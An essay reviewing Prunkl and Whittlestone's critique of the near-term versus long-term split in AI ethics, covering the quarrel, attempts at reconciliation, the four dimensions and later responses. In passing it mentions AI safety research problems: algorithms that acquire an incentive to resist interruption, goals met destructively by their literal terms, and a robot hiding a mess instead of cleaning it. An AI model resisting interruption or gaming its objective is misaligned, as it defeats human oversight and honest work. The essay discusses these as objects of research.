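# Prunkl and Whittlestone's critique of the near-term and long-term split in AI ethics

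## How AI ethics came to be split into near-term and long-term work

During the 2010s, a research community formed to study how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe and beneficial. Its members, who included philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers, economists and sociologists, commonly sorted their subjects into two groups. "Near-term" work dealt with harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions about loans or prison sentences. "Long-term" work dealt with far more capable systems that nobody had yet built, and with the chance that people would lose control of them.

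In February 2020, at a conference in New York, Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence criticised the split between near-term and long-term work. Their paper, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels conflate several different questions, and proposed four dimensions as a clearer account. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who called the whole community "AI ethics and society", also noticed that people used the labels both to sort issues (the near/long-term distinction) and to describe a separation between groups of researchers (the divide). It helps to keep the distinction and the divide apart, because confused labels and conflict between researchers can each occur without the other.

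### What the two labels covered

The usual near-term examples were data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents involving self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. Algorithmic bias means that a computer system treats some groups of people worse than others, often because it learned from records of past unequal treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, by the legal scholars Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), had a longer list, which included who is liable when an AI-supported medical decision or a driverless car injures someone, and how to make AI-enabled decisions transparent and explainable. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, researchers already understood such issues fairly well, and most of the issues came out of recent progress in machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. The systems were narrow, meaning that each did one kind of task.

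Long-term examples centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A White House committee gave this definition in October 2016, in a passage quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away.

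Superintelligence, the step beyond AGI, would be a machine much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how such a machine might come about. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

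People who worry about superintelligence are usually worried about existential risk. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, gave what became the standard definition of the term. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A catastrophe can therefore be existential without killing everyone. A world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, would not count, because humanity could eventually recover.

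By 2019, researchers were using the label "long-term" for more than superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone found them applying it to the effects of advanced AI on international security, races between rival developers and the balance of power. These effects would last a long time, whether or not they were far off.

### The quarrel

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute traced the divide to the early disappointments of AI research. By his account, pioneers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. The predictions failed, the field went through a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow programs for particular tasks. Talk of human-level machines became a professional embarrassment. Baum cites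 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson on colleagues who avoided the subject because they feared for their respectability.

Two developments reopened the debate about superintelligent AI in the 2010s. Deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered artificial neural networks, began to work very well, which put narrow AI into everyday products and made the old predictions look less far-fetched. Then in 2014 Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, and celebrities including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking took up the theme. Many AI researchers disliked the attention. As Baum (2016) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, existing systems were nowhere near superintelligent and were causing problems of their own, so these researchers considered the subject irrelevant at best.

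In a 2016 New York Times opinion article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called warnings about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She wrote that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences while developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see. This is the distraction argument, which holds that attention to existential risk takes attention and resources away from present harms. Crawford also observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. For them, she wrote, an artificial predator might well be the biggest threat, but for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

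She and the law professor Ryan Calo gave more evidence for the case in *Nature* later that year (Crawford and Calo 2016). They cited a study in which Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-records searches. They also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones, though its maker published a rebuttal, which Parson and colleagues list beside the original. Their third example was a program for predicting complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send asthma patients home because the hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so the program's training records rarely showed them needing further care.

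Crawford and Calo wanted a "social-systems analysis" of AI, a study of its effects on all parties at every stage from conception to regulation. They called thought experiments about superintelligence valuable but insufficient. They were most troubled by the lack of any agreed method for assessing the *sustained* effects of deployed systems on populations, so "near-term" was already an awkward name for their concern.

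Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had a different objection. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016 he compared worrying about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Ng had been using the comparison since 2015, and he explained it in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Centuries from now, people may be dying of pollution in an overcrowded Mars colony. That would be a real emergency, but nobody today could do anything useful about it. Ng saw no path from the software he was building to software that turns evil, and he did not know how to work productively on such a distant danger. His own worry was jobs, and he suggested that governments might pay displaced workers to study. He was milder than Crawford about other people's priorities, and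 told the 2016 audience that he did not object to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one.

On the other side, some researchers held that the problems of advanced AI matter far more than present ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone name Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark as examples. As Baum reconstructed the argument, all human lives count equally, including those of people not yet born. There could be vastly more of them than there are people alive now, so anything that affects whether they exist, or how well they live, matters enormously even if it is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that the future could hold a thousand times as many lives as the present. A 1% chance of losing all of them would then weigh ten times as much as the certain loss of everyone now living. By this reasoning, an issue such as racial bias in sentencing is a lower priority unless it affects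 the long-term future. Baum found this conclusion harsh and ironic, since the same principle of equality also underlies opposition to racial bias.

The calculation works only if someone can do something now to change the odds, which Ng doubted. Bostrom's institute offered a partial answer in its 2016 submission to the White House, which MIRI excerpted. The institute listed four research topics that it called "shovel ready", including how to stop an algorithm from acquiring an incentive to resist interruption and how to stop it from meeting the literal terms of its goal in a destructive way. Researchers could study both problems with existing algorithms, and some had begun to. Neither Ng nor Bostrom could show whether the results would carry over to a superintelligent machine.

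It is also less clear than the quarrel suggests which side was distracting attention from the other. Parson and colleagues judged that existential threats dominated press and popular accounts, and that researchers arguing for more immediate risks at first struggled to win similar attention. But they found that the near-term cluster was larger in scholarly work. Near-term concerns also took priority in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, noted that many speakers at the 2016 White House events put short-term concerns ahead of AGI, and the committee concluded, in the report MIRI quoted, that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Crawford's charge therefore fits the press better than it fits scholarly work or the government. The effect on funding is harder to judge, because the millions that donors gave to work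 on superintelligence might not otherwise have gone to research on bias.

The White House committee also defended its view by arguing that, over the near to medium term, the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund some research on the longer term. If that was right, much of the dispute had little bearing on what anyone should do next.

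### Attempts to bring the two sides together

Baum's 2018 proposal was based on a similar idea. He called the two factions "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. In a summary of the paper, he defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers could build within a few years. He admitted that the factions were a generalisation, since some experts accept both claims, and he based his description of them on reading and personal contact rather than a survey.

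Baum sought to reconcile futurists and presentists by looking at why people joined each side. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence because they see it as a grand scientific achievement, while others care about the far future and came to AI only because it might shape that future. Most presentists are engineers and scientists who prefer systems they can build and test, and some of them care about how those systems affect society. Both factions therefore contain people who care about AI's effects on society and people who care mainly about the AI itself. Baum proposed dividing the field between these two groups instead, which he called "societalists" and "intellectualists". He sided with the societalists because, he argued, everyone has a responsibility to help society.

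Societalists of both kinds, he argued, could then work together in three areas:

- **Social norms.** If AI researchers come to see public benefit as part of their job, the norm should outlast any particular technology. What is long-term AI today will be near-term AI one day, and the norm will already be in place.
- **Technical research.** Baum's example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues on unintended harms. One of its problems is the cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it, a fault that would matter in a household gadget and in a much more powerful machine.
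- **Policy.** Work on today's rules gives lawyers and officials a grasp of the technology that they will need later, and legislators can word some rules broadly enough to survive technical change.

The technical case is the strongest of these, because Baum could point to an actual agenda that people from both factions had praised. The case for norms is based on an analogy with norms against slavery and racism, which have lasted, but it is hard to know whether a professional norm among AI researchers would last as well under commercial pressure. Baum also advised starting with near-term issues because AI researchers find them easier to accept, and expected some of the people persuaded this way to take up the long-term cause later, which a presentist might reasonably see as recruitment.

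He closed by rewriting Crawford's passage to criticize intellectual triumphalism instead, the celebration of AI purely as a scientific feat. His version keeps her concern about inequality and adds a sentence on existential threat. It omits her sentence about sexism and racism in machine-learning algorithms, which were much of what she was angry about.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the next attempt in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, published in January 2019 in the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, an institution on the long-term side. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They looked for connections between the issues themselves, rather than for interests that the factions shared, as Baum had. They argued that people who care about the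 long term should attend to the short term because research directions, policies and collaborations that take shape now could significantly affect later outcomes. People who care about the short term, they added, could use the forecasting and contingency planning that long-term researchers do.

The first of the two reasons in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* is a causal claim. If it is true, long-term researchers cannot do their own job properly while ignoring present-day policy. The second is an offer of useful methods, which someone working on biased sentencing software could decline without contradicting themselves. The case for engaging with the other side is therefore stronger for long-term researchers than for near-term ones. Neither reason answers Crawford's complaint about who gets the money and the audience.

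In February 2019, Parson and colleagues at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, also described two clusters of work, one on applications that were already here or about to arrive and the other on existential risk. But they focused on the wide gap between the clusters, which they thought was receiving too little study. Through their AI PULSE project, they set out to fill this gap, beginning with a workshop in May 2018 and a collection of seven papers. They said they did not think the two ends were unimportant, but that plenty of excellent people were already working on them.

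Parson and colleagues distinguished the middle range from the near term by the kind of decision an AI system takes part in. Current systems contribute to decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a bank's decision to lend. In the middle range, AI might do something similar on so large a scale that its effects change in kind. It might also take over outcomes that no single actor now controls, such as those that emerge from markets, or do things that nobody does at present. Their examples include an AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any existing company does, AI involved in the work of courts and legislatures, and new means of influencing what people want. They distinguished the middle range from the long term by human control. In the middle range, AI does not direct itself, and people still largely develop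 and deploy it, though they conceded that the practical extent of that control may be ambiguous. They described the middle range as some combination of time-scale and intensity of impact, without separating the two.

All of these authors wanted to reconcile the two sides, but most kept the terms that divided them. Baum still sorted his societalists into "near-term" and "long-term" groups. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the issues as two sets to be bridged, and Parson and colleagues located their middle range by its distance from both ends. Amodei came closest to giving up the labels when he said, in an interview that Baum cites, that the distinction was unnecessary for the problems in his own technical agenda.

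## What the 2020 paper argues

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* is a six-page paper that Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Prunkl's institute in Oxford had a reputation for long-term work, while Whittlestone's centre in Cambridge covered a wider mix of subjects. The programme, AIES's *Paper Session 8* (2020), lists their talk as the last of six in an afternoon session. The first talk was about a role-playing game that explores how short-, mid- and long-term effects of AI are related, so the vocabulary they were criticising was in use in the same session.

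Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that researchers have to divide up the field to find collaborators and notice gaps. Researchers can do this by sector, such as medicine or the military, or by discipline. But AI's effects cut across sectors and disciplines, so Prunkl and Whittlestone thought it could also help to group research by the priorities and assumptions behind it. The near/long-term distinction was an attempt to do this, but they argued that it groups research badly and that people had come to rely on it too much.

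### Several questions under two labels

Someone who calls an issue "near-term" might mean that it arises soon, that existing technology causes it, that researchers understand it well, that the stakes are modest, or that its effects will not last. Any of these can be true while the others are false. To show that writers mix up these meanings, Prunkl and Whittlestone sorted short quotations from five publications into a table by what each phrase refers to.

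The clearest case comes from Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written in 2017 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Brundage defined short-term issues as those "society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. He defined long-term issues as those that arise only when AI is much more advanced, or that become much bigger then. The first definition depends on the date and the second on the technology, so some issues fit both. Automated surveillance is on his short-term list, for example, but better AI could make it far more intrusive. A new problem caused in ten years' time by systems like today's would fit neither definition, because society is not grappling with it now and it would not depend on much more advanced AI.

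Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", because advanced AI might come sooner than many people expected, but he kept it as a useful first approximation. The rest of his discussion supports Prunkl and Whittlestone's critique even more strongly than the two definitions they quote. Within a few paragraphs, he adds that long-term issues have very long-lasting consequences and much larger stakes, and that people who work on existing problems can be surer that the problems are real. He therefore uses the two labels to make claims about date, technology, duration, scale and certainty.

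The other quotations in the table vary in strength as evidence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that immediate challenges have "fairly clear players and parameters" and that longer-term ones are "less certain", so their definition depends partly on how much is known. The quotation from Krakovna's *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) is weaker because she was not proposing a definition. Her phrase "problem X that we are facing today" paraphrases what she often heard from people who dismissed worries about superintelligence.

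Five publications are enough to show that usage was inconsistent, but not how common each usage was. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not survey researchers, and they do not explain how they picked the quotations.

Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that each label names a cluster of features that tend to occur together. Near-term issues typically arise now or soon from current or foreseeable systems, vary in scale and mostly have immediate consequences. Long-term issues typically arise far in the future from large advances in AI, and include severe risks whose consequences last a very long time. On this view, the labels work well enough for typical cases but fail for issues that have only some of a cluster's features.

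### Lost information and misreading

Prunkl and Whittlestone claim that relying on the two clusters does harm in two ways, one of which is that it hides differences between people who share a label. They say someone might work on current applications of AI because they believe that people alive today should come first, that advanced AI is remote or unpredictable, or that present problems are as serious as any that AI will ever cause. Rapid progress in AI would give someone with the second belief a good reason to change subject, but it might not persuade someone with the first.

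People on the long-term side differ just as much. Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda that Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss, described four routes to catastrophe:

- Rulers could use AI for surveillance, lie detection and manipulation, and make totalitarian government very hard to remove.
- AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until people can no longer manage it.
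- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals do not fully match human values.
- Competition could force everyone to keep sacrificing what they value in order to hold on to power and wealth.

Only the third is about machines with the wrong goals. A specialist in arms control and a specialist in machine learning could both call themselves long-term researchers even though their work has very little in common.

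Prunkl and Whittlestone add that a two-way split may have led researchers to neglect effects that fall between the immediate and the very distant. Here they rely on Parson and colleagues, who made the same complaint a year earlier. Neither group counted how much research addressed each kind of subject.

The other harm is that people misread each other, and the example is a 2016 dispute in *MIT Technology Review*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the alarm about superintelligence and to Bostrom's use of opinion surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. He responded with his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it. Of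 the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described anything over 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had expressly denied that his argument required a breakthrough to be close. Bostrom had argued that superintelligent AI could do unlimited harm and that people should start work on the problem well in advance. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so by Etzioni's reasoning he saw no threat. By the same reasoning, neither did Bostrom, who thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little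 weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell said that by this logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

They also raised the simpler objection that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Bostrom had asked about it in his survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity on balance.

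Etzioni's published response was conciliatory. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed the agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell". He did not address the point that Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date.

According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on these risks today. That seems right, but the episode is weak evidence against the labels, since Etzioni could have noticed the disclaimer in Bostrom's book without any new vocabulary. Dates do matter, though. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept later in the paper that preparing for advanced AI seems more urgent to someone who expects fast progress. So Etzioni's figures are evidence about urgency, but Dafoe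 and Russell were right that they are not evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

### The four dimensions

In place of the two labels, Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four dimensions on which research priorities differ:

- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or possible effects much further into the future.
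- Certainty: whether to study issues that are well understood or ones that are more speculative.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to those that could be very large.

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree. AI can become much more advanced without approaching superintelligence, and an effect can arrive in five or ten years rather than tomorrow or in the next century.

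Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the first two dimensions, capabilities and impacts, differently from the last two, certainty and extremity. Capabilities and impacts both relate to time, so "near-term" or "long-term" could reasonably refer to either. Someone who says "long-term AI research" may mean distant technology or distant consequences, and a listener can easily pick the wrong one. Certainty and extremity have no direct connection with time. An effect can be huge and immediate, or small and remote. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore regard them as motives for choosing one subject over another.

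Prunkl and Whittlestone support this with statements from researchers and funders. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on advanced AI, said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply, which is a reason based on extremity. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is based on certainty, because he did not see how anyone could work productively on a problem so little understood.

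Meanings and motives can overlap. Many people choose their subject because they care about the distant future, as Baum had observed of some futurists, so for them impacts is a motive as well as a meaning. The distinction is clearer when applied to the words themselves, since "long-term" can literally mean "far in the future" but not "enormous".

Prunkl and Whittlestone also admit that the dimensions are not independent. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible effects may have to accept more speculation. They suggest that this tension between extremity and certainty is perhaps a central cause of the divide. If so, much of the hostility arises because the two sides settle differently a trade-off that every researcher faces. Prunkl and Whittlestone see room for compromise in problems with fairly high stakes that are still close enough to current trends for researchers to make progress.

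### Placing research on the map

Prunkl and Whittlestone also use capabilities and impacts as the axes of a plot. The horizontal axis runs from the capabilities of current systems to those of very advanced ones, and the vertical axis runs from immediate impacts to distant ones. If the near/long-term distinction were adequate, all research would fall in the bottom left or top right corner. They use the plot to draw attention to the rest of the space.

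Prunkl and Whittlestone place a few research groups on their chart. The AI Now Institute at New York University, whose 2018 report Crawford co-wrote, sits in the bottom left corner because it studies the present effects of present systems. Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of Prunkl's institute, stretches across the top because it studies lasting effects, whatever technology produces them. Whittlestone's centre covers a much wider area. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own work in the upper left, on the medium- to long-term effects of AI that exists now or will exist fairly soon. They say they chose that area mainly because others had neglected it.

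Three research questions that are not in the paper show how the dimensions work. The first is about software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, the second is about the spread of such software through society, and the third is the classic worry about superintelligence.

| Research question | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a risk-scoring tool that courts now use treat black defendants unfairly? | Current | Immediate | Fairly high | Serious, but limited in scale |
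| Could today's algorithms make inequality last for generations? | Current | Distant | Low to moderate | Possibly very large |
| Could a superintelligent machine cause human extinction? | Far more advanced | Distant | Low | As large as possible |

The old labels describe the first and third questions well, because the first is near-term on every count and the third is long-term on every count. They fit the second poorly because it concerns near-term technology with long-term effects. If people file it under "near-term", it looks like another study of biased software, and they overlook the part about generations. If they file it under "long-term", they group it with questions about machines that do not exist, where a specialist in sentencing or lending is unlikely to look.

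Prunkl and Whittlestone raise a question very like the second one, and also ask how data-hungry applications may permanently change what people expect of privacy. They do not explain how the lasting damage would occur. A later article from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, goes slightly further. It describes how biased algorithms, rising technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality. This is a possible mechanism, but the article does not estimate how likely it is or how long the effects would last.

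The missing mechanism matters because Brundage had already said that most policy decisions about near-term, narrow systems were unlikely to have extremely long-lasting effects in themselves. He thought they were worth working on partly as practice for later. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote his definitions but do not answer this point. The upper left of the plot may be empty because the labels led researchers to overlook it, or because there is less to find there than Prunkl and Whittlestone hope.

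The example also shows an ambiguity in the impacts dimension, which combines when an issue arises with how long its consequences last. Prunkl and Whittlestone kept these separate when they listed what the old labels combine. Entrenched inequality would begin now and continue, while extinction through superintelligence would happen at some unknown date and be permanent. Both count as "distant" in the table, for different reasons. If superintelligence were five years away, the third question would be about an effect that is both near and permanent, which a single scale cannot express.

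The paper offers no procedure for settling such cases. The axes have no units, and there are no rules for scoring a project, so two careful people could place the same one in different spots. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed the research groups according to their own impressions. They acknowledge that others may disagree, and that placing any issue requires assumptions about open questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens human existence. They hope the plot will provoke debate about those questions, which it can do without exact measurement. But it cannot show how much research each region contains, which one would need to know before calling a region neglected.

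### The beliefs underneath, and what to do about them

A point on the plot shows what someone studies but not why. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought earlier discussions had not explored these reasons. They sorted the underlying disagreements into normative ones, about what matters, and empirical ones, about how things are.

One normative question is whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live in the future. Another is whether to put the worst-off members of society first. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that someone who puts the worst-off first is likely to work on fairness and social justice, whatever that person's views on extreme and certain effects.

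The empirical questions include how fast AI will progress and whether it will advance smoothly or in jumps. If progress is slow and gradual, there is time to solve today's problems before more advanced AI arrives, but if it is fast, preparation is urgent. People also disagree about how severe particular harms will be, such as the eventual damage from the loss of privacy, and about whether anyone can forecast or influence the distant future, which is the kind of doubt Ng raised.

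The near/long-term distinction doesn't separate disagreements about the speed of AI progress from disagreements about what we owe to future generations. Separating them is useful because new evidence about AI progress could resolve the first kind but not the second. Two researchers who disagree about future generations might still find a project they both consider worthwhile.

Prunkl and Whittlestone end with three recommendations. The first is that anyone who writes "near-term" or "long-term" should make clear whether the phrase refers to AI systems or to their effects on society, and should treat both as matters of degree. This takes almost no effort and would have fixed Brundage's pair of definitions.

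The second is to state the assumptions behind a project. Prunkl and Whittlestone commend Parson and colleagues for explaining that they chose the middle range because it suited their expertise and others were neglecting it. They also praise the preface to Dafoe's agenda for announcing its focus on extreme risks, but add that it could have given more of the reasoning. That criticism is fair. Dafoe gives good reasons for discussing risks more than opportunities, including that risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to deal with them. But his preface's only explanation for concentrating on *extreme* risks is that he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already give them priority, which gives other readers no reason to do the same.

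The third recommendation is to try to understand the motives and assumptions of people with other priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that conferences, workshops and journals could make room for debates about these differences. They hoped the recommendations would lead to more collaboration, less hostility, more coherent research agendas and the discovery of neglected subjects, but they had no trial or past case to show that they would. Their main example suggests that the third recommendation is the hardest to follow, because Bostrom had stated the relevant assumption plainly in his book and Etzioni still argued against a different one.

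## How researchers received and used the paper

Three commentaries on the paper appeared within six days of one another in March 2020, about a month after the conference. All three were favourable, and they came from both the near-term and long-term sides of the field.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that promotes public understanding of AI ethics, called the paper "much needed" in its *Research summary* (2020). It complained that near-term and long-term researchers take a reductionist view of each other's work and so miss research they could use. It valued the paper's four dimensions as a practical vocabulary for discussion between the two groups. It also called the divide "artificial", which goes further than Prunkl and Whittlestone did, since they thought that some quite fundamental disagreements lay beneath it. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed "race dynamics", meaning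 competition between AI developers, among long-term subjects. The institute mistakenly wrote "race relations" instead, which suggests how differently the two groups can understand the same words.

Rohin Shah covered the paper two days later in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people who work on making AI systems do what their designers intend. He agreed that the two labels mean many different things and supported more precise language. He also objected that "long-term" suggests effects will come only in the far future, although many people study those effects because they see a significant chance of them within a few decades.

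The paper only partly deals with this complaint. Someone who expects superhuman machines in 20 years can now say that they study advanced capabilities without mentioning a date. But the impacts dimension still mixes the date of an effect with its duration.

### MichaelA's objections

The most detailed response came from MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. MichaelA wrote as someone concerned with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks. MichaelA thought the paper would help people understand one another, but had four reservations.

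The most serious objection was that capabilities and impacts may be more closely linked than Prunkl and Whittlestone believe. If only very advanced AI had lasting effects, the labels "near-term" and "long-term" would work well enough. Prunkl and Whittlestone write that the two timescales "will be related", but they don't say how closely. MichaelA could not see how today's systems would cause lasting harm in either of their examples, entrenched inequality and changing privacy norms.

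This does not refute Prunkl and Whittlestone, who claim only that researchers may be neglecting such questions. MichaelA admitted spending little time on them, which tends to support that claim. The paper's lack of a mechanism is still a weakness.

MichaelA also wondered whether the disagreement came from the word "long-lasting". To a longtermist it means at least centuries, and perhaps millions of years, but Prunkl and Whittlestone might have meant decades, or a century or two. It is unclear from their text which they meant. They give 5 to 10 years as an example of "medium-term" but no figure for "long-term", although they advise others to be specific about that term. They do ask about consequences that are "very long-lasting and irreversible", and "irreversible" fits the longtermist reading better. MichaelA pointed out that the difference matters because a longtermist would not be very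 troubled to learn that researchers were neglecting effects that last 50 years.

The third reservation was about the name "AI ethics and society", which MichaelA thought a poor fit for technical safety work. The paper's definition does include that work, since it mentions computer science and "technical" solutions. But the complaint has some basis, because the three research groups that Prunkl and Whittlestone place on their plot mostly study society and policy. MichaelA's own suggestions, "AI safety and governance" and "AI alignment", have the opposite problem, since a sociologist who studies biased sentencing software would hardly recognise their work in either. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" later became the usual names for the two sides, so neither could serve as a name for the whole field.

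Finally, MichaelA questioned Prunkl and Whittlestone's claim that someone who puts the worst-off first is "likely" to choose to work on fairness or social justice. MichaelA accepted this as a prediction but denied that the choice follows from the principle. Someone could put the worst-off first and work on existential risk for that reason, if they gave future people the same weight as present ones and thought that an AI-supported tyranny could leave vast numbers of them as badly off as anyone alive today.

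The objection is a good one, and it shows that one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's claims is too strong. They expected a person to make the same choice whatever that person thought about extremity and certainty. But in the tyranny case the people who would suffer most are hypothetical, so the choice depends on how someone weighs extremity against certainty. People can't choose a research subject from a moral principle alone, because they also need beliefs about what is likely to happen. Prunkl and Whittlestone could easily accept this, since they had themselves separated moral from factual disagreements.

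### Cooperation without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who work on AI policy, used the paper for a more practical purpose in 2021. They accepted that views vary by degree along each of the four dimensions. They also pointed out that people disagree about how long the consequences of near-term problems last. Someone who thinks these consequences will fade, or be outweighed by much larger changes, has a reason to ignore present problems.

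Stix and Maas replied that present problems affect how well a society can cope with later ones. Surveillance, automation and military AI could become more disruptive as the technology improves, and early mistakes could weaken institutions or entrench unhelpful ways of thinking about AI. This gives long-term researchers a reason to care about near-term work. It is easier to believe than the claim that MichaelA doubted, because early harms need only leave people less prepared for later problems, not last for centuries themselves.

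Stix and Maas worried mainly that a quarrelling field would lose its influence on governments. They compared nanotechnology, where a public dispute in 2003 left people with a caricature of the subject, with two more successful cases. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on standards for recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped to prepare the arms treaty of 1972. Three hand-picked examples cannot show that unity caused the better outcomes, and Stix and Maas said only that division may have hurt nanotechnology.

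Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement" as a remedy, an idea from constitutional law. People who cannot agree on principles agree on a particular rule, each for their own reasons. Stix and Maas thought this was appropriate when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They gave the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

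Stix and Maas gave the example of a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some supporters would be worried about criminals, disinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, and others about a future open release of a far more advanced system. Both groups could support the same review before publication. Stix and Maas saw similar chances for agreement on limits to military AI and to tools for manipulating citizens.

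Prunkl and Whittlestone had recommended almost the opposite, which was to state and debate the assumptions behind a project. Their advice suits researchers planning a joint agenda, who have to know why a question matters because the reason determines what would count as an answer. The other advice suits people backing a rule, since they need only agree on what it says.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that leaving the reasons for an agreement undiscussed has a drawback. Nobody knows in advance where such an agreement will break. Suppose both groups support safety tests for new models, and a company then produces one that is free of measurable bias but much more capable. One group may be satisfied while the other is alarmed, and they will discover this only after the model exists. The open discussion that Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted would have warned them. Stix and Maas called such agreements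 a stopgap and accepted that deeper debate would be necessary over time. They also worried that people might agree only on vague principles, such as "responsible development", which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy.

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum whose field was solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) argued that all of these proposals except Baum's were too narrow. The others asked for limited cooperation, mainly on research, but the writer thought the two sides needed a broad political coalition against the AI companies. The writer argued that present and existential harms both come from the power of a few companies to take risks on everyone's behalf without oversight. On this view, people should use the press, protests, competition law and the courts to restrain the companies,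 whether language models were "stochastic parrots" (programs that string words together without understanding) or close to superintelligence.

Maas gave the writer substantial advice but disagreed on substantive points. The coalition depends on everybody accepting that corporate power is the root of the problem, while Stix and Maas did not ask the parties to agree on a cause. Someone who mainly fears that a careful, well-regulated laboratory will still lose control of its system therefore has less reason to join the coalition.

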